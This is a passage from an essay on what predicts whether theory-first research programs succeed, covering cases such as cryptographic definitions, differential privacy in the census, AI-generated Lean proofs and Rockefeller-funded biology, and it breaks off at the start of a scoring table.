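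Their objection about specifications has held up better. "The program does not crash" is the same short requirement for every library, which is part of why Anthropic's project could cover so many. A payroll system has no comparable ready-made requirement. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026). Keles considers verification mainstream by now but points out that verified systems can still have bugs (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026).

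Other companies are taking it up. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof, published by the security firm Zellic and its partner V12, that covers a complete program on x86 processors. x86 is harder to model than the processor in Anthropic's project but much more widely used. A historian writing in 1999 would have listed software verification as a failure. By the end of 2026 it looks more like a success that took half a century, and the decisive change came from outside the research program.

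### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s. It would use "assemblers", tiny machines that put atoms in place one at a time, to make almost anything the laws of nature allow. He presented the idea to the general public in a 1986 book and published his main technical book in 1992.

Nobody was building machines atom by atom. The closest anyone came was in 1989, when IBM physicists dragged 35 xenon atoms across a cold metal surface to spell "IBM", which is far from bonding atoms into a working machine. Chemists were the obvious people to develop the idea, but they already had good methods for making molecules by the trillion and no pressing problem that an assembler would have solved.

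In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a study for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser (2017) suggests that the advocates may also have hurt their own cause. They sought publicity before doing much technical work and wrote dismissively about neighboring, established sciences. Chemists resented the attention and worked to keep the field out. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler and funded more feasible chemistry and materials science.

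Muehlhauser says he is very unsure whether any of this mattered, since the field may have stayed small simply because assemblers are not feasible. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to work in the small spaces required and too sticky to let go of an atom. Drexler answered that assemblers would not need fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Smalley replied that those machines work in water and cannot make steel or a silicon chip.

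Quantum computing met similar doubts in the mid-1990s, but its theorists could suggest experiments that a physicist with an ion trap could try that year, and a result with even a single ion counted as progress. Drexler's plan had few steps that a chemist could finish in a few months and publish as chemistry.

### Having a problem and being able to act

"A practice that needs the theory" can mean that a practice exists, that the people in it experience the problem the theory addresses, or that they could act differently if they had the answer. The five programs score differently on each.

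| Program | A practice exists | Practitioners feel the problem | They can act on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnot's theory, 1824 | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Information theory, 1948 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program verification, 1979 | Yes | They feel the bugs, but few want proofs | Rarely, because of the cost |
| Quantum computing, 1994 | No | No | Only as small experiments in neighbouring fields |
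| Molecular nanotechnology, 1986 | No | No | No |

An engineering practice is easy to identify, but its existence is weak evidence that it needs the theory, since steam engineers and programmers both had practices and mostly worked without the theory. A better test is whether practitioners felt the problem the theory addresses, and old trade journals can help to show this. French engineers were arguing about the best substance for an engine years before Carnot published, so the evidence in that case doesn't depend on memoirs.

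The ability to act on a theory best fits the timing of its use. Bell Labs could use Shannon's theory at once, while engineers in the 1820s could do little with Carnot's and most programmers in 1979 could do little with verification. Both groups found a use for the theory later, after something else had changed, such as the machinery engineers could build or the work a proof required. The ability to act is therefore a better guide to how soon outsiders will use a theory than to whether they ever will. A funder could ask engineers in advance what stops them from using an answer, but in 1979 the reply would have been that proofs took too much work to write, and hardly anyone could have said when that would change.

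## Problems stated exactly

An exact problem statement names the objects it is about, lists the assumptions, and gives a condition for a solution that everyone would judge the same way. Program verification, for example, can't start until someone has written down exactly what the program should do. "Find a code for the 11 percent channel that runs at 0.45 bits per digit and gets fewer than one digit in a million wrong" is exact, because any two engineers who tested a proposed code would have to agree on the result. "Explain how animals and machines regulate themselves", which is roughly what Wiener was after, is not exact, because people could keep disagreeing about whether a given explanation was good enough.

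### What it means to keep a secret

A field can go a long time without an exact statement of its main problem. In *Proofs Probable*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the cryptographer Mihir Bellare remarks that people had used ciphers for 2,000 years without seriously asking what it means to break one.

*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) explained why a secure cipher must do more than stop an attacker from recovering the message. In the public-key schemes of the 1970s, such as RSA, anyone could encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of a secret key could decrypt it. The same message always produced the same encrypted text, so an eavesdropper who suspected that a message was either "yes" or "no" could encrypt both words and see which result matched. Schemes could also leak part of a message. For example, Richard Lipton had found that a proposed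 method for playing poker over the telephone leaked one bit of information about the hidden cards.

Goldwasser and Micali required that an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted form of a message be unable to feasibly work out anything about the message that they couldn't have worked out without seeing the encrypted form. An equivalent definition uses a game in which an attacker picks two messages, someone encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to guess which. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than chance. A scheme that always encrypts a message the same way fails this test, so secure encryption has to involve randomness.

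Their own scheme sends one bit at a time. In an example with small numbers, the receiver picks two secret primes, 3 and 7, and publishes their product, 21, together with the number 5. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number that shares no factor with 21, squares it, and sends the remainder after dividing by 21, which is always 1, 4 or 16. To send a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by 5 before taking the remainder, which gives 5, 20 or 17. The receiver divides the number received by 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 2 means it was 1.

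Factoring 21 is easy, but when the product is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to tell the two kinds of number apart without the secret primes. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could learn anything about the message could also tell them apart. The guarantee therefore depends on an explicit condition, that telling them apart is infeasible, and a large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would overturn it.

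Goldwasser and the other founders of RESI cite this move from patching schemes to proving them secure as their precedent. According to Rogaway's *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), thousands of papers followed the same pattern of definition, scheme and proof, and by 2004 about half of the papers at the leading conferences did. The definitions also let researchers build on one another's work. For example, someone designing a voting system could use any encryption scheme that met the definition without knowing how the scheme worked internally.

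In an example from Rogaway's own work, practitioners had long wanted encryption that both hides a message and reveals tampering. They assumed they could combine a method for each, but some combinations fail, and nobody defined the joint goal until 2000. Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency released an efficient scheme for it. Rogaway broke the scheme in less than a day, and another group also broke it right away. He says they could do this because they had a definition. In his experience, the first person to define a complicated goal can usually break all the existing schemes for it without much effort. A funder could look for such breaks early, because they appear long before anyone can say whether a program has succeeded.

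### Correct proofs about the wrong thing

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have spent years criticising this approach. In their first paper on it, *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that theorems and proofs are often of limited relevance to cryptography and lead to confusing papers. Some of their best evidence is in a later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019).

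One of their cases is Bluetooth, in which two devices must agree on a secret key before they can communicate privately. Each device sends the other a point on a curve, represented by two numbers, and combines the point it receives with its own secret number. Both devices then display six digits calculated from the exchange, and the owner checks that they match. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security. Nine years later, two researchers found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. An attacker positioned between the devices replaces the second number of each point with zero, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with a key that the attacker knows. The six digits still match because the devices calculate them from only the first number of each point. Lindell had treated each point as a single object, so in his model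 any change to a point would have changed the digits.

In other cases the definition was too narrow. In 1984 Goldwasser, Micali and Ronald Rivest defined a secure digital signature as one that nobody else can forge. Suppose people enter an online lottery by signing their chosen numbers, and Alice wins. Under some schemes that meet the definition, Bob can then create a key that makes Alice's signature look like his, and claim the prize. Nobody in 1984 was worried about people claiming other people's signatures. In 2015 someone found a similar attack on a draft of the system that Let's Encrypt uses to certify websites. It would have let an attacker impersonate any site, but the designers fixed the flaw before release.

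In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, the cryptographer Goldreich (2006) called the claims in Koblitz and Menezes's first paper "utterly wrong". The paper's examples are hard to dismiss, but they don't favour going back to schemes without definitions. Koblitz and Menezes say that proofs rule out some kinds of attack and let testers concentrate on others. They also describe how attackers repeatedly broke the encryption of web traffic by exploiting details missing from researchers' models. Each time, researchers changed both the system and the model, and then someone found another omission. The process was slow, but researchers could say exactly what the previous proof had failed to cover.

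Rogaway acknowledges a mistake in a definition of secure key distribution that he and Bellare published. In the definition, the attacker sees either a real key or a random one and has to say which, but can make no further queries after seeing it. Charles Rackoff soon found that this restriction made the definition too weak for some uses. Rogaway thinks that first attempts at complex definitions usually contain poor choices or errors, and that people can best judge a definition in retrospect, mainly by how many others use it. That test is of little help to a funder, who has to predict later use in advance.

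### A number for privacy

A national census used differential privacy about fifteen years after it was defined. The idea behind it dates from the 1960s, when social scientists found a way to ask embarrassing questions while giving respondents what Fredrikson, in *Provable Privacy*, calls plausible deniability. Suppose a survey asks whether people have used illegal drugs. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The recorded answer is true with probability 3/4.

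A drug user is three times as likely to answer "yes" (3/4) as anyone else (1/4). If an employer thought there was a 10 percent chance that a certain worker used drugs, a "yes" should raise this to 25 percent, which leaves plenty of doubt. But the researcher can still estimate the share of people who use drugs. If that share is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2, so 40 percent saying "yes" suggests that about 30 percent are users.

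*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) gave a general definition based on this kind of ratio. A method of publishing results is differentially private, with parameter ε (epsilon), if no output is more than *e*^ε times as likely with one database as with any other that differs in one person's record. For the coin method the largest ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy, and if ε is zero the output doesn't depend on the data.

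An organisation that people trust with their true answers can publish a much more accurate count with the same ε. It adds one random number to the count, and Dwork and colleagues proved that this number need only average 1/ε in size, or about 0.9, however many people are in the database. With 10,000 respondents, the coin method's estimate would be off by about 70 on average.

The definition doesn't cover everything people might call a loss of privacy. If a database shows that smokers are more likely to develop heart disease, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those not in the database. Dwork and colleagues do not count this as a violation. They also left ε as "a parameter chosen by policy", which became a problem when the US Census Bureau used the definition.

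The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its researchers used the published tables of the 2010 census to reconstruct individual records that matched about 46 percent of the population exactly on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For the 2020 tables that states use to draw electoral districts, the Bureau chose an ε of 17.14 for the data on people, under a slightly relaxed version of the definition. On its own, this guarantee allows an output to be about 28 million (*e*^17.14) times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. Supporters replied that this is a worst case over all the tables together and that the real risk is much lower. If they are right, most of the reassurance comes from something other than the guarantee.

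Many users of census data complained instead that the Bureau had added too much noise. Some census blocks appeared to contain children but no adults. The demographer Steven Ruggles argued that the Bureau went well beyond what confidentiality law required, and that many of the matches in its reconstruction could have come from guessing. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the method, but federal judges refused to block it. The Bureau added no noise to the state totals, which determine seats in Congress.

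Differential privacy counts as a success here because an outside body, the US Census Bureau, used it for its stated purpose. The definition could not determine how much accuracy a country should give up for privacy, but it let both sides argue about a known amount of noise. The Bureau had kept important details of its earlier method, which swapped records between households, secret.

### Definitions that turn out to agree

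Logicians in the 1930s had better evidence that they had found the right definition of "procedure". Hilbert had asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic follows from the axioms. If someone had found one, other logicians could have recognised it by examining it, without a definition. But proving that none exists required saying what all possible procedures have in common.

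An earlier candidate had already failed. Roughly, it covered calculations in which the number of times each step repeats is fixed before the repetition begins. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that a person could calculate, given enough time and paper, but that grows too fast for any calculation of this kind.

By 1936 there were several broader candidate definitions. Kurt Gödel had defined calculable functions by systems of equations, Alonzo Church used a notation for building functions out of other functions, and Turing described his machine. These definitions looked very different but picked out exactly the same functions. Emil Post independently published something very close to Turing's machine in the same year. In the dialogue between Alex and Elizabeth, Elizabeth wonders whether such agreement means that the definitions are "carving reality at some joint". Altair thinks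 the definition is useful to people even though it doesn't exist in the world the way a falling apple does.

Gödel knew that Church's definition matched his own but still doubted that either captured everything a person could calculate. He accepted that they did after reading Turing's analysis of what someone does when calculating with pencil and paper. gjm, a commenter on Altair's post, thought that Turing's practical work on computers came out of this theory and not the other way round. Either way, the agreement between the definitions was visible about a decade before general-purpose electronic computers existed, so it could have served as an early sign of the program's success.

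In cryptography, Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987) similarly proved, in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, that three definitions of secure encryption were equivalent, and took this as evidence that cryptographers had found the right one. The evidence was weaker than in computability, partly because the definitions were not all equivalent in their original forms. All three also covered only attackers who listen, and by 2003 attackers were sending altered messages to web servers and timing the replies. Agreement between independent definitions makes it unlikely that the result depends on one author's taste or notation, but every author may have left out the same thing. Rogaway gives a related reason for caution in a later talk, *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012), where he insists that people invent definitions rather than discover them in reality.

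### Hull's theory of memorising lists

Clark Hull's theory of rote learning shows that a program can be exact and still fail. Hull, a Yale psychologist, and five colleagues, including a logician, published a book in 1940 on how people memorise lists of nonsense syllables. The book set out undefined terms, definitions and fewer than twenty postulates, partly in symbolic logic, and derived some fifty theorems from them for experimenters to check.

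For example, people find the middle of a list harder to learn than the ends. Hull supposed that learners form associations between distant syllables as well as neighbouring ones, and that each association passing over a syllable makes that syllable harder to produce. In the simplest version of the argument, a syllable's difficulty depends on the number of pairs that span it. For a list of seven syllables, the counts are 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0, so the fourth syllable should be the hardest. Hull also supposed that this interference fades quickly with rest, so spacing out practice should help the middle of the list most. Carl Hovland, who co-wrote the book, found in experiments that it did.

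Real lists are usually hardest a little after the middle, so the theory needed further assumptions, with constants fitted to the data. In 1953 two psychologists plotted the errors at each position as a share of all errors. The curves for different ways of practising were nearly the same, which suggested that spacing had reduced errors by about the same proportion throughout the list. Few people ever built on the 1940 system. Hull himself had moved on to a broader theory of behaviour, which psychologists also gradually dropped after his death in 1952.

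Hull's theory started from a known result, so it is not a pure case of theory coming first. But the development of the axioms came well before any use for them, and the problems were at least as exact as those in cryptography. Rogaway advises that a definition needs a market, meaning people who already want the notion defined. When he worked at IBM, the security engineers were devoted to a system called Kerberos but could not explain what problem it solved. He assumed they weren't wasting their time, which led him to the problem of key distribution. Hull's exact statements concerned nonsense syllables, which mattered to hardly anyone outside the laboratory. Their exactness did make it easier to find out that the theory was in trouble, which memeticists never managed to do with theirs.

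### What AI-generated proofs change

Until recently, a program could state a problem exactly and still go decades without a solution. In the late 2000s Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis stated a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is, roughly, how much the value changes on average when that variable flips. They conjectured that if such a polynomial has degree *d* and its value varies appreciably from one input to another, then some variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*.

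Without the condition about varying, the average of a million variables would be a counterexample, because it has degree 1 and no single variable has much influence on it. The condition excludes it because, on random inputs, the average is almost always close to one half.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why the conjecture matters for quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm looks at its input *T* times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer could look up the most influential variable, then repeat with those left until the answer was nearly certain. So if the conjecture holds, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one.

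Because the statement was exact, people could work on it without caring about quantum computers, and several did. Some graduate students organised their whole research around it. In 2019 two mathematicians announced a 19-page proof. Aaronson welcomed it in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, but it turned out to be wrong. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture using an unreleased Anthropic model. Its paper, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), came with a complete version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

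Other AI-generated proofs that autumn settled much older questions. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports a 17.4-million-line Lean proof of a conjecture from 1859. OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2, as he recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), but because the problem was stated exactly, a proof could show that they were wrong.

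People can't necessarily build on a proof just because it has been checked. When OpenAI released 372 results in October, humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) worked through the proof of the conjecture about polynomials and reorganised it into four main steps, with help from Anthropic's public models. Researchers need this kind of explanation to use a proof as a model for solving other problems.

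People can also misunderstand what a correct theorem implies. One computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the new theorem had ended hopes of quantum supremacy, where quantum computers outperform ordinary ones. Aaronson replied that the theorem ruled out only a kind of speedup that he and most others already doubted. It does not apply to Shor's algorithm, for instance, which relies on an input with a repeating pattern.

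For a program that already has the right definitions, AI can now shorten the wait between stating a problem and solving it from decades to weeks. This makes exact statements more valuable and a long list of theorems less impressive. But a proof checker does not check whether the definitions fit the world. If Lindell had written his Bluetooth proof in Lean, Lean could have accepted it, and the attack would still have worked.

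AI may help people find definitions too, by quickly working out the consequences of many candidates, but someone still has to recognise when a consequence is wrong. A machine in 1927 could have proved many theorems about the narrow class of calculations that logicians were studying. To see that the class was too narrow, someone had to notice that it excluded a calculation a person could carry out.

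## Sustained funding and a connected research community

Researchers need funding even when their problem is stated exactly. Funding looks like the easiest of the five features to score, because foundations keep financial records. It is harder to tell whether funding distinguishes successful programs from failed ones or only sustains both.

### Weaver's grantees

In 1932, the Rockefeller Foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, in charge of its natural sciences division. He persuaded the trustees to concentrate on bringing the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. His program gave out roughly $90 million before he retired in 1959 (Rees, *Warren Weaver*, 1987). The foundation's 1938 report called the field "molecular biology", probably the first use of the term.

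In the late 1960s the geneticist George Beadle identified 18 people who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology and won Nobel prizes between 1954 and 1965. Fifteen of them had received Rockefeller funding, on average more than 19 years before the prize. FreakTakes, a newsletter that presents Weaver as a model for today's AI philanthropists, misreports Beadle's count of 18 people as 18 prizes.

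The 19 years rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the foundation funded scientists who were already famous, but they don't show that the money made the difference. In 1932 Weaver's division had about $2 million a year, a large share of all the money available for research in the United States, so a promising young biologist with any outside support had a good chance of getting it from him. Beadle also counted only winners. To turn his 15 out of 18 into a likelihood ratio, we would need to know how many unsuccessful biologists also had Rockefeller money. Max Delbrück, a physicist who moved into biology, wrote to Weaver in 1967 that he could hardly have made his contributions without the foundation's support. He may well have been right, but people tend to overstate their debt when writing to former patrons.

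According to Kohler's *The Management of Science*, Weaver's typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years, usually to apply a physical technique to a biological problem. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects. That autumn Simon Flexner, the head of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, complained that the officers were "sold" on their own program and that it was odd for mathematicians and physicists to dominate biology. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, was more sympathetic but doubted that large sums would produce quick results. He expected knowledge to accumulate slowly and become important over a few decades, which is roughly what happened. According to FreakTakes, Weaver kept about 80 percent of his division's budget in the field for about two decades, although many of the key experiments barely worked in the first five years.

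Weaver's funding for molecular biology went largely to centrifuges, isotopes and people who could use them, so it was not a theory-first program. He also supported a program that was theory-first.

### Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics

Nicolas Rashevsky was a Ukrainian-born physicist at Westinghouse in Pittsburgh, where he studied how liquid droplets grow and divide. *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics* (Abraham, 2004) repeats his story that he once asked a biologist at a party whether living cells divided in the same way. The biologist replied that nobody knew, and that nobody could know, because this was biology. Rashevsky set out to build a mathematical biology modeled on theoretical physics.

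In one of his simplest models, a cell is a round drop of radius *r* that takes in food through its surface and converts it throughout its volume. If the concentration of food is *n*₀ outside and *n* inside, and *h* and *q* are constants, then each second the drop takes in

4π*r*² × *h*(*n*₀ − *n*)

and converts

(4/3)π*r*³ × *qn*

The two amounts balance when *n* = *n*₀ / (1 + *qr*/3*h*). When *qr* equals 3*h*, the concentration of food inside the drop is half that outside, and in a drop with twice that radius it is a third. The concentration is lower in a larger drop because volume grows faster than surface area. Rashevsky used equations of this kind and the drop's surface tension to try to calculate the size at which a cell must split in two.

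Westinghouse laid Rashevsky off in 1934, and a Rockefeller board gave him a one-year fellowship at the University of Chicago. The next year it agreed to pay his whole salary for a year and part of it for two more. The foundation also put $2,000 toward publishing his 1938 book and supported Alston Householder, a mathematician in his group. In 1949 it offered $7,500 over three years if Rashevsky could raise the same amount elsewhere, which he did. The foundation's share came to $2,500 a year, well under half of Weaver's typical project grant in the early 1930s, when a dollar bought considerably more.

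Weaver had asked for outside opinions from the start. In 1934 the physiologist W. J. V. Osterhout told him that Rashevsky was so ignorant of biology that he often made mistakes, but that he deserved encouragement if he would work with a competent biologist. Two years later the Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang observed that Rashevsky's calculations repeatedly required him to choose between several assumptions, and that he seemed increasingly to choose whichever made the mathematics simplest. Rashevsky wrote that same year that his field was interesting partly for its "internal logical consistency and beauty". A later Chicago colleague told a story in which the head of the physiology department walked into Rashevsky's office, saw only a desk and a man with a pencil, and asked where his apparatus was. Rashevsky answered that he was a mathematical biologist. The department threw him out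 after a year but later took him back, in a separate building.

By the late 1940s Nicolas Rashevsky had a professorship, students, his own academic unit and a journal, the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, which he edited. He published on cell division and nerves, as well as on the movement of snakes, the sizes of cities and the interaction of social classes. Warren Weaver complained that he produced many very short papers full of references to his other very short papers. Rashevsky's former student Alvin Weinberg thought he covered so many subjects that he could hardly bring any of his models to a decisive test.

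Weaver was still fairly hopeful. In 1950 he guessed that out of 20 well-informed scientists, five would have no use for the work and 15 would want somebody to support it, but only about five of those 15 would be confident that it would succeed. He thought biologists might begin to take it seriously after another five or ten years of progress. In 1951 he told Rashevsky not to expect more Rockefeller money, because other funders had arrived and the foundation's job was to help in the earliest stages.

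In the mid-1950s the university cut Rashevsky's budget, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did not renew two grants. Abraham reports several explanations. Robert Rosen, another former student, believed that the university was punishing Rashevsky for refusing to get rid of colleagues whom a congressional committee had accused of Communist sympathies. The university had a large deficit, and its dean of medicine denied that the cuts were excessive. The historian Evelyn Fox Keller suggested that the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 made Rashevsky's approach look outdated. In 1956 eight scholars, including the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, protested in the journal *Science*. Rashevsky's supporters said the number of full-time members had fallen from seven to three.

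The cuts can't explain why biologists had not used the theories, because by then biologists had been ignoring or criticising them for about twenty years. Abraham attributes the resistance mainly to Rashevsky's lack of contact with experiments and his indifference to prediction. Like Rashevsky, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra came from the physical sciences and started with idealised cases, but people could use their predator-prey equations to predict how two species would affect each other's numbers.

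Rashevsky's program failed by the standard of outside use, but his journal continues as the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology* and its field is thriving, though some people in it disdain his research. His admirers valued him more for creating a place where people could train than for any particular theory. Patrons funded that place whether or not the theories were good.

### Fields that funders set out to grow

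Muehlhauser wanted to know what philanthropists can do for a young field. He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of AI and partly because good histories of them existed, so his sample includes few forgotten failures. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases quickly. His main finding was that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work.

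Bioethics is his clearest success. Funders spent an estimated $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, which helped a mixed group of philosophers, theologians and others become the recognised experts on medical ethics. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in the subject, but by 1984, 84 percent of schools did. However, the money arrived when scandals and new technologies such as heart transplants were raising questions that the American Medical Association had declined to answer. In Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over such questions, bioethicists remained less important. Bioethics is therefore at least as much evidence that demand for a field's answers helps it succeed as that patronage does.

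The conservative legal movement in the United States shows that results can depend heavily on what donors fund. Its donors first funded regional law firms, which became close to local businesses and dropped their principles when these conflicted with the businesses' interests. A 1980 report for one of the donor foundations explained the problem. The donors then moved their money to groups that worked on national issues and recruited law students, with much better results.

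Cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them, has survived without succeeding. Philanthropists have kept it going since the 1960s, and molecular nanotechnology since the 1980s. Both fields have grown slowly, and both may be infeasible.

### How long fields take to support themselves

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology, and asked when each became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and skilled people without depending on a particular small group of funders or researchers. They judged that eight had done so: AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, DNA nanotechnology, genetic circuits and meat grown from cells. The other two were molecular nanotechnology and a program to reverse ageing by repairing the damage it does.

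For every field and year, they recorded whether each of 29 factors was present, such as a prestigious advocate or an early prototype. Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, taking 5 (genetic circuits), 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 (cultured meat) years from the first deliberate work, a median of 18. The other two were still not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years.

One of the 29 factors was "risk tolerant funding", which meant more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from sources that accepted a real chance of failure. All eight self-sustaining fields had it by the time they became established, and the other two fields had it for a decade or more. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so in this sample, knowing that a field had such funding would not help a funder predict whether it would become self-sustaining. Snodin also points out that the eight could hardly have lacked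 it, because a field that can attract enough money usually has some. The two fields that had funding but did not become self-sustaining are more informative. Cybernetics would be a third, since it faded despite government backing.

Two other factors did separate the groups. The eight successful fields all had early prototypes when they became self-sustaining, and none faced general hostility from established scientists. The two failed fields lacked prototypes and met such hostility. Two failures are thin evidence, and Snodin suspects he and Kinniment found them through circles that favour very ambitious technologies. The same person also scored each field's factors and chose the year it became established, usually after 10 to 20 hours of research, so they could easily have picked a year because several factors appeared together in it.

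Becoming self-sustaining is also a lower standard than success. Fusion power counts as established from 1955, but nobody built a fusion power station in the decades that followed. The durations still suggest that one or two three-year grants are almost never enough to make a field self-sustaining.

### Counting co-authors

Funding is at best an indirect sign that a program is working. A more direct sign might be whether its members share enough methods and questions to work together. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) looked for this in the publications of eight fields. They linked people who had written a paper together and followed each field's network as the field grew.

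In a young field, the co-authorship network consists of small separate groups. At some point many of these groups join into one large cluster, in which a chain of co-authors connects almost any two researchers. Bettencourt and colleagues interpret this as the moment when a field acquires shared concepts and techniques. The exception was cold fusion, the 1989 claim that nuclear fusion could take place in a jar at room temperature. Hundreds of papers on it appeared, but the large cluster never formed.

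Bettencourt and Kaiser, in *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, describe the growth of such a network with a simple formula. If *N* is the number of authors so far, the number of links is

*c* × *N*^α

where *c* and α (alpha) are constants for each field. If α is 1, doubling the number of authors doubles the number of links, so the average stays the same. If α is 1.36, doubling the authors multiplies the links by 2.57, and the average per author rises by 28 percent. For almost every field they studied, α was between 1.05 and 1.38. For cold fusion it was about 1.

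| Field | α | Authors when the large cluster formed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic inflation | 1.38 | 121 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 79 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 5,605 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 5,054 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 178 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | 60 |
| Cold fusion | about 1 | never |

String theory, which proposes that the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings, has almost the highest exponent in the table, although no experiment has confirmed it. Its exponent is well above that of research on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause scrapie in sheep. The exponent measures how well a research community works. String theorists evidently share problems and techniques that let them work together productively, and they could do so even if the theory were wrong.

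Even as a measure of community, the exponent has weaknesses. A paper with three authors creates three links and a paper with ten creates 45, so a field's exponent can rise just because its papers have more authors. It also misses connections between people who work alone. Church, Turing and Post each published their 1936 definitions of calculation as sole authors, and a map of co-authorship that year would not have shown that they were converging on the same idea. The formula is least accurate for small fields. For string theory at 79 authors it gives 0.43 links per author, but the measured figure was 1.24. A funder looking at a program with a few dozen members could learn more by reading its papers and seeing whether people build on results from outside their own group, a test on which Rashevsky's papers would have done badly.

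Cold fusion is also the only clear failure in the table, so an indicator that distinguishes it from the other programs may reflect something general about failed programs or something peculiar to cold fusion.

### Which came first

Quantum computing is an example of funding following success. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* (Snodin and Kinniment) dates the field's establishment to 1996, when the American government announced funding for it. Two years earlier, Shor's algorithm had shown that a quantum computer could break widely used encryption. Anyone who scored the field in 1997 would have found strong funding, but theorists had done the decisive work with much less.

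By contrast, funders lost interest in RNA vaccines in the mid-1990s because injected RNA caused dangerous inflammation in animals. Two scientists kept working on the problem for about a decade and solved it in 2005, after which commercial interest began. A funder who took the lack of support in 2000 as a bad sign would have missed one of the most useful technologies on the list.

Programs can also gain funding because of a mistake. In 1951 a false report of controlled fusion convinced several governments that they were behind, and they rapidly expanded their own programs.

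Weaver began funding molecular biology when it had few results. By the 1950s, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the field's rapid progress was attracting more funding from government and industry. Weaver's early grants could have helped cause that success, but much of the later money was a response to it. A scorer therefore has to record when a program received its money as well as how much it received.

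Funding can follow results, but it can just as easily attract a research community without them. A committee of Rockefeller trustees warned in 1934 that if a foundation announces an interest in anthropology or astronomy, many institutions will become enthusiastic about it. The same would presumably happen with the theory of AI alignment. Within a few years the field could have conferences, students and a dense network of co-authors, but these would not be evidence that its founding ideas were right.

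Funders rely on one another's judgment, so support from several of them is weaker evidence of a program's merit than if each judged independently. When Weaver withdrew support from Rashevsky's work in 1951, he reasoned that the agencies now paying for it supported only activities that had already largely proved their worth. Within about four years, Rashevsky had lost two of his NIH grants and more than half of his staff.

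## Scoring twelve programs on all five features

Funding looks unhelpful in Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields, and exact problems look helpful in cryptography, but those findings come from different programs. The table below scores the same twelve programs, six successes and six failures, on all five features so that the features can be compared fairly. A "yes" means the program clearly had the feature. A central quantity counts if two outsiders could get the same number for a real case, whether or not anyone was waiting for it. A practice counts if its practitioners already felt the difficulty, even if they couldn't yet act on an answer. Patronage counts if somebody had committed money or posts to this work for several years.

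The scores depend on what people could have known by an early date in each program. Chaos theory has no single founding work, so it gets the same date as catastrophe theory. Memetics gets 1997, when its journal began, because the word coined in 1976 did not yet name a research program. "Disputed" means a careful scorer could score the feature either way.

| Program and date | Central quantity | Exemplars | Practice | Exact problems | Patronage |
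|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Successes** | | | | | |
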